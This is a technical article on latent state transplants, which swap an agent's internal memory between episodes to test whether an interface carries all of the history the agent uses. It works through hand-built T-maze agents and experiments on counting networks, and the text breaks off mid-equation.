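# Transplanting latent states between episodes to test whether an interface is a sufficient Markov state

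## What a latent state transplant is and what it is meant to test

A latent state transplant is an experiment on an artificial agent or predictive model that has an internal memory. The experimenter stops a run partway through, overwrites the memory with a copy from a different run, and lets the system continue. Its later behaviour is evidence about whether that memory holds the information about the past that the system acts on. Engineers often intend a single variable to hold this information, but training a neural network doesn't guarantee that it does.

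The T-maze, a classic memory test that *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) credits to Bakker (2001), illustrates the idea. An agent starts at one end of a corridor, receives a cue about which side of the far junction holds the reward, walks to the junction and turns. In the 2025 paper's version, each observation is four binary digits. Two give the cue and stay at zero everywhere except the starting square, and the other two mark the corridor and the junction. The correct turn earns 4 points and the wrong one loses 0.1.

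Suppose a trained agent runs a maze twice, once with a left cue and once with a right cue, and both runs would end in the correct turn if left alone. We stop both at the fifth square, where the observations are identical, copy the memory from the left-cue run into the right-cue run, and let the right-cue run continue. If the agent now turns left, the copied memory caused the turn, and the agent misses the reward, which is still on the right. If it turns right, the original cue probably reached the junction by some route other than the memory we replaced.

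### The parts of the system

An *episode* is one run from reset to end or, for a sequence model such as a language model, one input sequence. The *history* at a given moment is all the observations, actions and rewards in the episode so far. History matters under *partial observability*, when the current observation leaves out something relevant. In Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, an agent in a maze sees a door that could be in many places, each requiring a different action.

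Most agents keep a summary of their history because the full history grows with every step. In Murphy's description, the agent passes its internal state to a policy, the policy picks an action, the environment returns a new observation, and an update function computes the next internal state from the old state, the action and the observation. A neural network that performs this update with the same weights at every step is a recurrent network, and the vector it carries forward is its recurrent state.

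A *world model* often keeps a similar summary, but it is used for more than choosing the next action. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) defines a world model broadly as a learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decisions. An agent can use such a model to predict what an action would lead to before taking it.

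In all these systems, one module writes a summary of the past and a *downstream module* reads it to produce predictions or actions. The *interface* is the variable said to carry that summary, but the running system may have other connections between the modules that its diagram doesn't show. Any route other than the interface by which history reaches the downstream module is a *side channel*.

Side channels can run through the outside world. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* that a robot policy can store a cue in the robot's own pose, as a person might keep a hand on the left wall to remember to turn left. To count the bits in a robot's memory, they therefore require that only the memory carry information across time, and they test separately for leaks through the body and the current observations.

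### Two conditions for a sufficient Markov state

The strongest claim anyone can make for an interface is that it is a *sufficient Markov state*: a summary that, once known, leaves the rest of the history with nothing to add about the future, and that can be updated from itself and the next input. Write *h* for the history, *z* for the summary, *a* for the next action and *o* for the observation that follows it. The prediction condition is

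P(*o* | *h*, *a*) = P(*o* | *z*, *a*)

for every history and action. The update condition is that some fixed function *f* gives the next summary:

*z*′ = *f*(*z*, *a*, *o*).

*Approximate information state for approximate planning and reinforcement learning* (Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues, 2020) uses both conditions and adds a separate one for reward.

The prediction condition covers only the next observation, but together with the update condition it covers the whole future. Take two steps, with actions *a*₁ and *a*₂ and observations *o*₁ and *o*₂. The probability of the pair of observations is P(*o*₁ | *h*, *a*₁) times P(*o*₂ | *h*, *a*₁, *o*₁, *a*₂). The prediction condition lets *z* replace *h* in the first factor. The update condition gives the new summary *z*′ from *z*, *a*₁ and *o*₁, and the prediction condition applied to *z*′ gives the second factor. Both factors can therefore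 be calculated without *h*. The same argument extends to any number of steps.

Each condition can hold without the other. In *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, Sinha and Mahajan (2024) use a window of recent observations and actions as their example of a summary that an agent can always update but that need not be sufficient. In the T-maze, an agent can easily maintain a window of three observations by dropping the oldest and adding the newest, but the cue drops out of the window a few squares into the corridor.

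The opposite failure, in which a summary supports correct predictions but cannot be updated correctly, is easier to miss. For example, a summary might hold only the agent's position in the corridor, then add the cue at the junction. This is enough to predict the next observation at every square and the reward for each turn at the junction. But the summary fails the update condition because the cue cannot be computed from "ninth square" and "junction".

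A transformer can leave a cue out of its current state and look back at it when needed, but a recurrent network cannot. Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024) note in *Bridging State and History Representations* that transformers do not satisfy the update condition. Li and colleagues encountered the practical consequence when they trained a compact memory to copy the internal state of a teacher with access to the full history. Across five settings, at most two of eight training runs produced a sufficient memory. Their explanation is that the teacher's state at a given moment need not contain a cue that the teacher can fetch later.

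How much information a summary must hold also depends on what later observations will provide. In another of Li and colleagues' tasks, a robot observes which of two sides to grasp from and which of two slots to place into, and then waits. Its action during the wait is the same in every case, but its memory must hold two bits. It needs only one bit after the grasp and none after the placement. If the robot will be shown the slot again before having to use it, its memory need not hold that information during the wait.

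The idea has several precursors. In control theory the standard summary is the belief state, the probability of each possible hidden state given the history, and Subramanian and colleagues trace its use in such problems to Åström (1965). Zhu describes a two-step update that pushes the old probabilities through the known dynamics, then reweights them by how well each state explains the new observation. In the T-maze, the probability that the reward is on the left starts at one half, jumps to zero or one at the cue, and stays there. An information state is a more general summary, which need only predict the expected reward and its own next value. Subramanian and colleagues credit the informal idea to Kwakernaak (1965). Computational mechanics, a theory of pattern in random processes, defines a related summary using prediction alone. Shalizi and Crutchfield's *Computational Mechanics* (2001)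 groups two histories into the same causal state exactly when they give the same probabilities for every future. *Taxonomy of Prediction* (2025) gives the update condition for causal states, which is that the current causal state and the next symbol determine the next causal state. Causal states are also the smallest optimal summary, whereas a sufficient Markov state need not be small and can trivially be the full history.

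### Sufficient for what, and for whom

The claim that the past has nothing to add about the future once the state is known must specify which part of the future matters. In the T-maze, a summary that tracks only the agent's position predicts every later observation up to the turn, because the cue never reappears, but it is useless for choosing which way to turn. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints*, makes the general point that a state sufficient for predicting observations may discard distinctions that affect reward or the choice of action.

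A state can also be sufficient for choosing actions without being sufficient for predicting observations. If a television on the corridor wall shows a film unrelated to the reward, position and cue are still enough to act on, but they don't predict the next frame. Subramanian and colleagues describe a formal version of this case, in which a system has two components that evolve independently and the reward depends on only one of them. That component is an information state for control, but it cannot predict the full observation.

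Ni and colleagues order the main notions by which implies which. A summary that can be updated and predicts both rewards and observations also predicts rewards and its own next value. Any summary that predicts rewards and its own next value is enough to determine the value of each action under the best policy. The reverse implications do not hold in general. This ordering is compatible with Kim's warning, because Ni and colleagues require reward prediction from the start and Kim's example leaves it out.

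An interface can also be sufficient for the downstream module, for the task, or for both. *Module sufficiency* means the interface carries all the history the downstream module uses. *Task sufficiency* means the interface carries enough history to predict or act as well as the full history allows.

An agent that has lost the cue and always turns left has module sufficiency, because its policy uses no history and even an empty interface omits nothing the policy needs. It lacks task sufficiency and misses the reward half the time. A second agent holds the cue perfectly in memory, but it also walks closer to the left wall after a left cue, and its policy depends on its distance from that wall. Its interface has task sufficiency but lacks module sufficiency, because some of the history the policy uses reaches it through the wall distance instead of the interface.

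Both claims are stronger than the claim that the interface influences behaviour at all. A single changed turn can establish that influence. How much more a pass or a failure shows depends on the design of the experiment. A two-bit task makes the logic easy to check by hand.

### The procedure

A *transplant* replaces the interface's value in one episode, the *recipient*, with its value in another, the *donor*. The basic protocol has six steps.

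1. **Choose a donor and a recipient.** They should form a *discordant pair*, meaning that their histories imply different outputs under the same later inputs. Two left-cue episodes can't reveal whether the memory carried the cue, since the correct turn is left whichever memory the agent has.
2. **Choose the moment.** It has to fall after the cue has gone and before the agent uses it. Taking both values at the same square also matters, because the memory may track progress along the corridor as well as the cue.
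3. **Replace the value.** Overwrite the whole interface, including any cached copy that the downstream module might read instead.
4. **Hold everything else fixed.** Weights, current observation, other internal variables and random seeds stay as they were in the recipient.
5. **Run on.** The inputs that arrive after the transplant are the *continuation*, and it has to last until the fact in question affects the output. In the corridor the right action is "forward" whatever the cue was, so an experimenter who stops one step after the swap sees no difference and learns nothing.
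6. **Compare the result with both histories.** The output may match what the donor's history implies, what the recipient's history implies, or neither.

Holding everything else fixed takes the most work in practice. *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (2026), an audit of robot policies, brings two different histories back to an identical present and then queries the frozen policy once with each memory. Every non-memory input is the same, including camera images, proprioception, the instruction, the controller's state and the clocks. This also keeps the test fair, because each memory is paired with a present that its own history could have produced. If the corridor walls were red after a left cue and blue after a right one, a transplant would create a combination that the agent never saw in training, and an odd turn might only reflect the unfamiliar input.

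The usual score is the *donor-following rate*, the share of discordant pairs in which the output after a transplant is the one the donor's history implies. The test needs pairs in both directions, because an agent that always turns left would score 100% if every donor came from a left-cue episode, but 50% if half came from right-cue episodes.

Controls separate the effect of the donor's fact from the effect of the replacement itself. A *sham transplant* runs the replacement procedure but puts back the recipient's own value, so any change in behaviour exposes a fault in the procedure. A *same-fact swap* uses a donor that agrees with the recipient on the fact being tested. If swapping one left-cue memory for another also disturbs the turn, something other than the cue is responsible. *Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (2026), which transplants the written summaries of a reinforcement learning agent,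 adds a comparison with a summary reset to its initial value, which helps distinguish an agent misled by the donor's memory from one that has only lost its own.

### Why decoding the past is a different test

An easier way to examine a memory is to train a probe, a small classifier that tries to recover a past fact from the memory's contents. If the probe recovers the cue correctly in every episode, the memory contains the cue, but the policy may not use it. For the agent that walks close to one wall, the probe would score perfectly whether the policy used the memory, the wall or both, because the probe is trained only on the memory's contents. In a transplant, the experimenter changes the value that the policy reads and then observes the action.

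Memories can hold information that good behaviour doesn't need. In one of Li and colleagues' tasks, a robot handles an object with one of up to 512 hidden masses, but the mass never affects the choices of the expert it imitates. When they added a separate memory trained to identify the mass, the policy succeeded in 90 to 97% of trials while carrying 4.1 to 6.0 extra bits. A probe could decode plenty from that memory, but its score would not show whether any of that information affected the robot's choices.

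Measurements can also underestimate what a memory contains. On the task that requires two bits, a coarse readout of a recurrent network's state measured only 1.06 bits because the unmeasured part of the state also carried history. Kim's list of common mistakes in evaluating world models includes treating representation probes as evidence about planning. Kim's remedy is to test the representation in control.

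Probes have the advantage of identifying the specific information they detect. A transplant moves the interface's entire contents at once, including information nobody thought to look for, so a change in behaviour shows that something in the contents matters but not what. Discordant pairs that differ in a single fact narrow this down, and a probe can help choose when to swap by showing when that fact is present in the memory.

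## What passing and failing show: a two-bit memory task worked by hand

We can work out every transplant on paper for a slightly modified T-maze. The agent sees a cue *c* on the first square and a signal *s* halfway along the corridor. Each is 0 or 1 with equal chance, independent of the other. The correct turn at the junction is given by *c* XOR *s*, with left if the two bits match and right if they differ. An agent that remembers only one of the bits can do no better than guess.

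We write each history as two digits, the cue followed by the signal. The correct turn is left after 00 and 11, and right after 01 and 10. Four possible donors and four possible recipients make 16 pairs. Once the signal has passed, eight of these pairs are discordant. Four of the eight differ only in the cue (00 and 10, for example), and the other four differ only in the signal (00 and 01). Pairs that differ in both bits have the same correct turn.

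If pairs were drawn at random, a transplant with no effect would score 50%, because the recipient would make its original turn, which matches the donor's in 8 of the 16 pairs. The score would be higher if one turn were more common. For example, if 90% of episodes ended in a left turn, two random episodes would end the same way 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), and that would be the score. Over discordant pairs, where the donor and recipient originally turn different ways, a transplant with no effect scores zero however common either turn is.

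### Agent 1 stores the cue and the signal separately

Agent 1 stores the cue in one register and the signal in another, and its policy computes their XOR at the junction. Suppose the agent's designers call the cue register "the memory", and an experimenter transplants only that register, after the signal. The recipient then turns according to the XOR of the donor's cue and its own signal.

If the pair differs only in the cue, the recipient has the same signal as the donor, so it turns as the donor would and the donor-following rate is 100%. If the pair differs only in the signal, the experimenter has replaced the cue with an identical one, so the recipient's turn doesn't change and the rate is 0%. Over all eight discordant pairs, the rate is 50%.

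An experimenter who builds pairs that differ only in the cue will therefore see a perfect score. That score is a false pass for the claim that the cue register carries all the history the policy uses. Such pairs test only whether the register carries the cue, so testing the full claim also requires pairs that differ in each of the other facts the policy uses.

The 50% average is also ambiguous, because an agent that the transplant scrambled into turning at random would follow the donor in about half of the discordant pairs too. Splitting the score by which fact differs separates the two cases, because random turns give about 50% in both groups, while Agent 1 scores 100% in one and 0% in the other. Random pairing would have been even less informative, because over all 16 pairs, moving the cue register scores 50%, the same as doing nothing.

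### Agent 2 stores only the answer

Agent 2 has a single register. It copies the cue into the register at the start and flips the value if the signal is 1, so the register holds the correct turn after the signal. Transplanting the register at that point gives a donor-following rate of 100% over the eight discordant pairs.

Moving the register before the signal takes more care. With donor 00 and recipient 11, the recipient receives a register containing cue 0, then sees its own signal, which is 1, and turns right. That is the correct turn for cue 0 followed by signal 1, so the memory has worked. Comparing this turn with the donor's actual turn, which was left, would make it look like a failure. The proper comparison is with the turn implied by the donor's history up to the transplant followed by the recipient's signal.

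With that comparison, Agent 2 scores 100% on every pair with different cues. If its turn is instead compared with the donor's actual turn, it scores 50%, because the two signals agree only half the time. Agent 1, whose memory is incomplete, also scores 50% under the right comparison, so the wrong one makes Agent 2's complete memory look no better.

Which pairs are discordant also depends on when the transplant happens. Histories 00 and 11 are discordant before the signal, when one has shown only the cue 0 and the other only the cue 1, but not after it. Histories 00 and 01 are identical before the signal and become discordant after it. Timing also affects the robot's output, because a robot still carrying out actions it chose before a swap will appear unaffected by its new memory.

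Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, describe the same rule for experiments that alter a network's internal values. The target is the behaviour that would have occurred if one variable had taken a different value and everything else had stayed the same. To obtain it, they take a symbolic program that describes the task, freeze the environment, change the variable and run the program forward. Another way to obtain a target is to restart the donor from its saved state and feed it the recipient's later inputs. The program gives the correct turn, whereas the restarted donor gives the turn this agent would make, even if that turn is wrong.

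### Agent 3 stores three copies

Agent 3 works like Agent 2 but keeps a copy of its answer in each of three registers and takes a majority vote at the junction. If the experimenter moves one register after the signal, the other two outvote it, so the donor-following rate is 0% over all eight discordant pairs, even though a probe trained on that register would recover the correct turn in every episode. If the experimenter moves any two registers, the rate is 100%.

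The 0% is good evidence that one register does not carry all the history the policy uses. The policy still uses that register, and counts its vote equally with the others. An experimenter who tested the three registers one at a time would find no effect from any of them, and might wrongly conclude that the agent had no memory.

The only general remedy is to move registers in groups, but the number of possible groups grows quickly, from seven with three registers to more than a million with twenty. Grant and colleagues cite several studies that found similar redundancy in trained networks, where parts duplicated one another or combined in ways that are hard to enumerate.

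### Agent 4 forgets the signal

Agent 4 stores the cue and ignores the signal. It turns left after cue 0 and right after cue 1, which is correct half the time, when the signal is 0. If the experimenter moves its entire state, the recipient always turns as the donor would have.

This is a true pass for module sufficiency because the only past information the policy uses is the cue, which the state carries. It does not establish task sufficiency, which would require the state to carry the signal, since no agent can reliably find the reward without it.

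The two ways of working out what the donor's history implies give different scores here. Agent 4 scores 100% against a restarted donor, but 50% against the correct turn over the eight discordant pairs, which is also its ordinary success rate. Scoring the transplant against the restarted donor and reporting ordinary success separately is cleaner, because a single score against the correct turn mixes faults in the memory with faults in the policy.

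Together, the two results can support the stronger claim. If the policy's behaviour depends on the past only through the interface, and the agent does as well as the full history allows, then the interface must carry enough information for the task. But the interface can also carry enough information when the agent does poorly. For example, an agent might store both bits perfectly but have a policy that never reads the signal. Its success rate would be 50%, and a probe would be the right tool for finding out that its memory held both bits.

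### The general condition

All four results follow from one equation. Let *z* be the value of the interface, *w* the contents of any side channels, and *u* the continuation. The output is some function of the three:

output = *g*(*z*, *w*, *u*).

Both *z* and *w* depend on the history. The donor's values are *z*(D) and *w*(D), and the recipient's are *z*(R) and *w*(R). A transplant produces *g*(*z*(D), *w*(R), *u*). Given the same continuation, the donor would have produced *g*(*z*(D), *w*(D), *u*). A pass means these two outputs are equal.

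Module sufficiency requires more than one such equality. For each interface value and each continuation, the output must stay the same whatever the side channels contain:

*g*(*z*, *w*, *u*) = *g*(*z*, *w*′, *u*) for all *w* and *w*′ that episodes can produce.

This is a *screening condition*, because the interface screens the output off from the rest of the history. For an agent that acts partly at random, the same condition applies to the probabilities of its actions. A single transplant checks the condition at only two values of *w*, the donor's and the recipient's. If those values are the same in whatever leaks through the side channel, the test passes despite the leak. Agent 1 passed for this reason on pairs that differed only in the cue.

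A stronger design is to take the interface value from one donor, put it into many recipients with different histories, and give them all the same continuation. This tests the condition by holding *z* and *u* constant while varying *w*. The table shows the resulting turns when the donor's history is 01 and the transplant occurs after the signal.

| What the experimenter moves | Recipient 00 | Recipient 01 | Recipient 10 | Recipient 11 |
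|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1, cue register only | left | right | left | right |
| Agent 2, its one register | right | right | right | right |
| Agent 3, one of three copies | left | right | right | left |
| Agent 4, entire state | left | left | left | left |

Agents 2 and 4 satisfy the condition because each makes the same turn for every recipient. Agent 1's turn changes with the recipient's signal, which shows that the signal travels outside the cue register. Agent 3 makes the turn each recipient would have made without the transplant. The experimenter can see all this without knowing the correct turn, but must know that it is a right turn to see that Agent 4's consistent answer is wrong.

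With only the first donor, Agent 4 produces the same row as an agent that always turns left and uses no history. With donor 10, Agent 4 turns right for every recipient, while the other agent still turns left. Constant turns across recipients show that nothing outside the interface affects the turn, and a difference between donors shows that the interface has some effect on it.

The experimenter should also vary the recipients. If a side channel changes the output in a tenth of possible recipients, a test on ten chosen at random will miss it 35% of the time, and a test on thirty will miss it about 4% of the time. In a real network, small numerical differences can alter an output too, so the experimenter needs sham transplants to see how much variation the procedure causes by itself.

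A policy can perform well by using a side channel, so good performance can't replace this test. Li and colleagues created a side channel in their robot task by leaking the placement slot into the robot's observations, which raised success from 59% to 96%. They then looked for policies that placed the object correctly but held too little in memory to explain the placement. This check caught 11 of 15 policies with a 2-millimetre leak and 8 of 14 with a 4-millimetre leak, but only 4 of 16 with an 8-millimetre leak. It flagged none of 166 correct runs without a leak.

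### Moving the entire state passes by construction

Write *h* for a recurrent network's state and *x* for its next input. The update and the output are

*h*′ = *f*(*h*, *x*), output = *q*(*h*).

Suppose the interface is the whole of *h*. After the transplant, the recipient's state equals the donor's. Given the same next input, *f* produces the same next state in both, and *q* produces the same output. The same holds for every later input, so the recipient must behave as the donor would have behaved given the same inputs.

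In terms of the general condition, no *w* is left inside the network, so the output can't vary with it. This holds regardless of training or task, so an untrained network with random weights would score 100%, as would all four agents in the corridor if the experimenter moved every register. A perfect score on this test follows from how recurrent networks work and provides no evidence that this one has learned a good summary of the past.

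A failure, on the other hand, would show that the experimenter hadn't found the whole state. A long short-term memory network (LSTM), a common type of recurrent network, carries two vectors from step to step, and the experimenter might have moved only one. A network with several recurrent layers has a state in each. The program around the network may also hold a step counter, a running average for rescaling inputs, or a queue of actions it has already chosen. Moving every known part of the state is therefore a sensible first step, because it shows whether any part is missing.

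The result also covers only routes inside the network. In the corridor, the agent's position belongs to the environment, so a transplant doesn't change it. Li and colleagues' robot policy carries only a small discrete code from one step to the next. Transplanting that code moves the entire internal state but doesn't change the routes through the robot's body and observations.

A pass is evidence about what a network has learned only if the interface is just part of the state, such as one layer or the variable sent between two modules. Then *w* is not empty, and the network could have failed the test.

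### Combinations that never occur naturally

Another possible explanation for a failure is that the donor's *z* and the recipient's *w* form a combination that never arises in an ordinary episode, like the corridor with red and blue walls.

Suppose we give Agent 2 a checksum, a second copy of its answer that the policy compares with the register. If the two agree, the agent turns as the register indicates. If they disagree, it turns left. In ordinary episodes they always agree, so an engineer could delete the checksum without changing any turns. But moving only the register between discordant episodes always produces a disagreement, so the agent always turns left. The donor's turn is left in four of the eight pairs, so the donor-following rate drops from 100% to 50%.

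This technically violates the screening condition, since the checksum carries history and changed the output. But the transplant only shows how the agent responds to a fault that never occurs in normal episodes, not that the agent relies on the checksum to choose its turn.

This is hard to notice with two exits, because any default turn matches either the donor's history or the recipient's. In a maze with eight exits, an agent that took an exit matching neither history would stand out. A task with many possible outputs is therefore better for transplants than a task with two.

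Grant and colleagues prove that unnatural combinations are almost unavoidable when an experimenter replaces some coordinates of a vector and keeps others. Their simplest case is a disc of radius *r*, whose points represent the values a network naturally produces. Combining the horizontal position of the disc's rightmost point with the vertical position of its top point gives a new point at distance *r*√2 from the centre, outside the disc. The same thing happens for every shape except a box aligned with the axes. In practice, they found that three widely used intervention methods all moved internal values away from their natural distribution.

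The proof concerns parts of one vector, but the same reasoning applies to an interface and its side channels. Unless every value of *z* can occur with every value of *w*, some transplants will create a pair that never otherwise occurs.

An unnatural state can be harmless. When the experimenter moves two of Agent 3's three copies between discordant episodes, the registers disagree, which never happens in ordinary running, but the vote is still correct. Grant and colleagues call such a divergence harmless if the later computation gives the same result with or without it. They add that whether a divergence is harmless depends on the claim. A divergence that doesn't affect the final output may still invalidate a conclusion about an intermediate step.

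Their examples also show that an unnatural state can produce a false pass. In one small network, three hidden units feed a score, and a positive score means class A. Class A inputs activate the first or second unit, and class B inputs activate none. Grant and colleagues add the average difference between the classes to two class B inputs. Both switch to class A, as an experimenter looking for the network's representation of the class would hope. But one switches only because the third unit turns on, and that unit plays no role in ordinary classification because no natural input from either class activates it.

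In an extended version of the network, the same altered input stays in class A while a separate context value is below 0.75, but jumps to a third class above 0.75. Natural inputs reach that class only when the context value exceeds 1. A test that used only low context values would have missed the jump. Grant and colleagues therefore recommend testing an intervention in several contexts and reporting how far it moves the network from its natural states.

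They also tried to reduce the problem by training the intervention to keep altered values close to natural ones. On a synthetic task with ten classes, this cut their measure of divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, with accuracy above 99% in both cases. On classes the intervention had not been trained on, lower divergence was associated with higher accuracy. They warn that reducing divergence lowers the risk of activating hidden pathways but doesn't remove it.

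One control for a transplant, the same-fact swap, can expose a mismatch unrelated to the fact being tested, such as a memory of red walls in a corridor with blue ones. It wouldn't expose the checksum, because two episodes with the same answer have the same checksum. Moving the register and the checksum together would restore the score to 100%, but that would also happen if the checksum were an ordinary side channel. To find out whether it is one, the experimenter has to examine what the checksum does in episodes without a swap.

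Matching the donor and recipient on everything except the interface, as the audit of robot policies did, avoids unnatural combinations but makes it impossible to detect a side channel. If *w*(D) and *w*(R) are equal, then *g*(*z*(D), *w*(R), *u*) equals *g*(*z*(D), *w*(D), *u*), whatever the network does. A transplant between perfectly matched episodes is still a clean test of whether the interface influences behaviour. Varied recipients can detect a side channel, but they risk unnatural combinations. An experimenter who wants to claim both that the interface influences behaviour and that there is no side channel needs both kinds of pair.

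### How long the continuation has to run

A pass covers only the continuations that the experimenter ran. *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (Vaandrager and Melse, 2024) describes the same limit in software testing, where an engineer checks a program against a specification without seeing inside it. No finite set of tests is sufficient by itself, because a faulty program can behave correctly for the length of the longest test and go wrong after that.

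The theory of finite state machines makes the limit precise. In the Myhill-Nerode theorem, two histories are equivalent if no continuation leads to different outputs. A memory has to distinguish two histories exactly when they are not equivalent, so the smallest machine for a task has one state for each class of equivalent histories. In the corridor, histories 00 and 11 are equivalent after the signal, and so are 01 and 10. Two states are therefore enough if we ignore the agent's position. Agent 2 uses two states, and Agent 1 uses four.

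Limiting the length of the test sequences gives a coarser version of this equivalence. *Minimization of automata* (Berstel, Boasson et al., 2010) defines one for each length *h*, treating two states as equivalent if no input sequence of length *h* or less separates them. Increasing *h* can split a group of equivalent states but never merge two groups.

Edward Moore showed in 1956 that input sequences of length *h* = *n* − 1 are always long enough for a machine with *n* states that produces an output at every input. *Experiments with Finite State Machines* (Saranakomana, 1975) gives a short proof. If lengthening the sequences by one input splits no group of states, further lengthening won't split any either, so the number of groups must rise by at least one at each length until the splitting stops. Sequences of length one produce at least two groups, unless all the states are equivalent. There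 can't be more than *n* groups, so the splitting must end by length *n* − 1. Berstel and colleagues give the worst case as *n* − 2 because they also count what the machine shows before any input arrives.

Saranakomana's worked example has nine states and three possible inputs. Single inputs sort the states into two groups, sequences of two into three groups, sequences of three into four, and sequences of four into five. Longer sequences split them no further. States 1 and 5 give identical outputs for every sequence of up to three inputs, but the inputs 1, 2, 3, 1 produce the outputs 1, 1, 1, 0 from state 1 and 1, 1, 1, 1 from state 5. An interface that failed to distinguish these two states would pass every transplant with a continuation of three inputs or fewer.

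Moore's bound is useful for a machine with nine states, but much less so for a neural network. Twenty binary registers can take more than a million combinations of values, so the bound allows a difference to stay hidden for a million steps. Software testers have the same difficulty. Vaandrager and Melse explain that testers usually assume a maximum number of states, but each additional yes-or-no variable in a program can double the number of states, and the size of a complete test set grows exponentially with the number of extra states.

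They propose assuming instead that every state of the program lies within a few inputs of some situation the tester already knows how to reach. This allows for far more states, and two established methods of generating tests are complete under it. An experimenter running transplants needs a similar assumption about when leftover history would show up in behaviour. Without one, the experimenter should report the length of the continuations with the result, as in "no difference within 50 steps".

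Short continuations mislead most during waiting periods. Li and colleagues' theory of minimal recurrent behavioural memory explains why by separating two quantities. The first is the information needed to choose the expert's current action, beyond what the current observation provides. The second is the information that memory must hold now for the agent to also match the expert at every later step.

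They define the second quantity by working backwards from the end of the episode. At the last step, two histories are compatible if they have the same observation and the same expert action. At any earlier step, they must also remain compatible after every next step that could follow both. Memory may merge compatible histories but must separate incompatible ones. If compatibility is transitive, meaning that two histories compatible with a third are always compatible with each other, the groups of compatible histories form the smallest memory that can reproduce the expert exactly.

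By this definition, the waiting robot needs two bits of memory before it grasps and places. The four combinations of side and slot are equally likely and share one waiting action, so the current action requires log₂ 1 = 0 bits. But any two combinations lead to different actions later, so the robot must keep all four distinct in memory, which takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits. In 32 training runs of one version of their policy, Li and colleagues measured 2.03 to 2.09 bits before the grasp and 1.00 bit after it.

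Suppose an experimenter transplants the robot's memory during the wait. If the continuation ends just after the grasp, a memory that holds only the grasp side will pass every time. The test covers both bits only if the continuation includes the placement. Li and colleagues prove more generally that, as the horizon grows, the groups of histories can only become finer and the number of bits cannot fall. Their proof applies to tasks where histories with the same current observation and action can also be followed by the same next steps.

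Some tasks need to be tested with different continuations as well as longer ones. In the memory chain, a standard benchmark that Li and colleagues also use, the agent sees several bits, waits, and is then asked for one of them. It needs all the bits until the question arrives, and then only the one asked for. If the experimenter always asked for the first bit, a memory that had lost all the others would still get a perfect score.

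The continuation must also be one that could have followed the donor's history. In the corridor, any signal can follow any cue, so every pair is usable. But if the maze showed the cue again just before the junction, a recipient given the donor's memory of cue 0 would see its own cue, 1. No real episode contains both, so the donor's history does not determine a correct answer. Li and colleagues define compatibility using only steps that could follow both histories, and a transplant test must restrict its pairs in the same way.

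## Counting networks: moving the hidden state of recurrent networks and transformers

Counting is a good task for testing transplants because the output can take many values. Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained small recurrent networks and transformers to reproduce a quantity, then moved internal states from one sequence to another. The recurrent networks carried a count from step to step. In the transformers, replacing the vector at one position almost never changed the output that followed.

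### The task and the networks

Each sequence has a start token, some demonstration tokens (D), a trigger token (T), one response token (R) for each demonstration token, and an end token. For a quantity of two, the sequence is "start D D T R R end". The network predicts each token from the ones before it. The length of the demonstration is unpredictable, but once the trigger arrives, the number of demonstration tokens determines every remaining token. A trial counts as correct only if the network predicts every response token and the end token correctly.

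The quantity is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 20. Grant and colleagues left 4, 9, 14 and 17 out of training, then tested each network on 15 sequences of every quantity, including those four.

The task has three versions. The Single-Object task has one kind of demonstration token, and the Multi-Object task has three kinds, mixed at random. In the Same-Object task, the demonstration and response use the same token, so the sequence for a quantity of two is "start C C T C C end".

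In all three, a network that knows each token's position could find the stopping point without counting. With five demonstration tokens, for example, the trigger is always the sixth token after the start and the last response is always the eleventh. The Variable-Length versions therefore give each token in the demonstration phase a 20% chance of being a "void" token, which the network must ignore, so the same quantity can take up different numbers of positions.

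The recurrent networks were LSTMs and gated recurrent units (GRUs), which are similar but have a single state vector. The standard transformers had two layers and used rotary positional encodings, which make attention depend on the distance between tokens. Other transformers had no positional encodings. The researchers trained each network on each task with five random seeds (six in an early version of the paper) and dropped networks that scored below 99%, so the transplants used networks that had learned to count.

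### Replacing one whole vector in a transformer

A transformer keeps a separate vector for every position in the sequence. In each layer, attention adds information from the vectors at earlier positions to the vector at the current position. Grant and colleagues replaced the entire vector at one response token, after the first layer, with a vector from a donor sequence. They did no training for this replacement and did not overwrite the vector at any other position.

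The choice of layer follows from the architecture. The output of the first layer is the only point where a position's vector can both contain information from earlier tokens and influence later positions. Before the first layer, the vector reflects only its own token, and after the second layer, it can no longer affect later positions.

One pair from the paper's list of examples is:

- donor: start D₁ D₃ D₃ T R R
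- recipient: start D₂ D₁ D₂ T R

Both sequences have a quantity of three. The donor has two responses so far and one left, while the recipient has one so far and two left. The experimenter replaces the vector at the recipient's last R with the vector at the donor's last R. If that vector carries the count and later positions rely on it, the recipient should produce one more R and then the end token. If later positions don't rely on it, the recipient should produce two more Rs before the end token. The next token is R either way, so the difference appears only at the token after that.

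Grant and colleagues call a state Markovian if behaviour follows the donor after the swap, and *anti-Markovian* if behaviour stays with the recipient. Accuracy on the anti-Markovian test is the share of trials in which the model still produces the recipient's original continuation, here "R R end". Unlike a high donor-following rate, high accuracy on this test means that the count did not transfer.

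Two sets of transformers with rotary encodings scored 0.964 and 0.949, so the swap disturbed behaviour in only about 4% and 5% of trials. Some of the undisturbed trials are uninformative because the donor and recipient may have the same number of responses left. If the experimenter draws the quantity and then a non-final response uniformly, this happens in about 10% of pairs. A vector that carried the whole count would therefore score about 0.10, far below the observed scores.

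Position is a possible confound. In the example, the donor's vector comes from the sixth token after the start and goes into the fifth position. This mismatch could make the vector harder for later positions to use even if it held the count. Some pairs match in position but differ in count. For example, "start D D D D T R" also ends at the sixth token, but it has three responses left, while the donor above has one. A failure on matched pairs would be stronger evidence than a failure on mismatched ones.

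### Carrying a count and recomputing it

In a GRU or LSTM, information from earlier tokens can reach later ones only through the state. By the first response, the network no longer has access to the demonstration tokens, so its state has to carry their count. For the same reason, a whole-state swap in a recurrent network passes the sufficiency test by construction.

A transformer can read the demonstration tokens again at every step. A single layer of attention is enough to compare the two quantities, because attention produces a weighted average of values:

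output = Σ *s*ᵢ*v*ᵢ / Σ *s*ᵢ

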